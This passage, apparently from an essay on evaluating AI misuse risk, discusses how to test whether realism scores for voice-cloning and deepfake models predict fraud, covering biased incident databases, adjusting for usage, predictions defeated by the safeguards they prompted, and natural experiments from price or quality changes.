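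Checking realism scores against incident databases would probably make realism look like a better predictor of harm than it is, because the news reports they draw on cover striking deepfakes more than inconspicuous bulk fraud. Platform records would be a fairer test, if platforms will share them. Evaluators would also have to adjust for how widely people use each model, because a popular model will appear in more fraud even if it is no more useful to criminals.

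A prediction can also fail because people acted on it. If a developer sees a worrying score and restricts the model, the expected fraud may never happen, and the score will wrongly look like a false alarm. The evaluator should therefore record which safeguards changed after the test.

Sudden changes in price, access or quality offer a cleaner check, because the other factors can stay almost the same. If a voice service halves its price without changing its voices, and scam calls made with it increase while other scam calls don't, the old price was probably deterring callers. If it releases a more faithful clone at the same price and more people lose money to callers who sound like their relatives, testing realism would have been the right choice.
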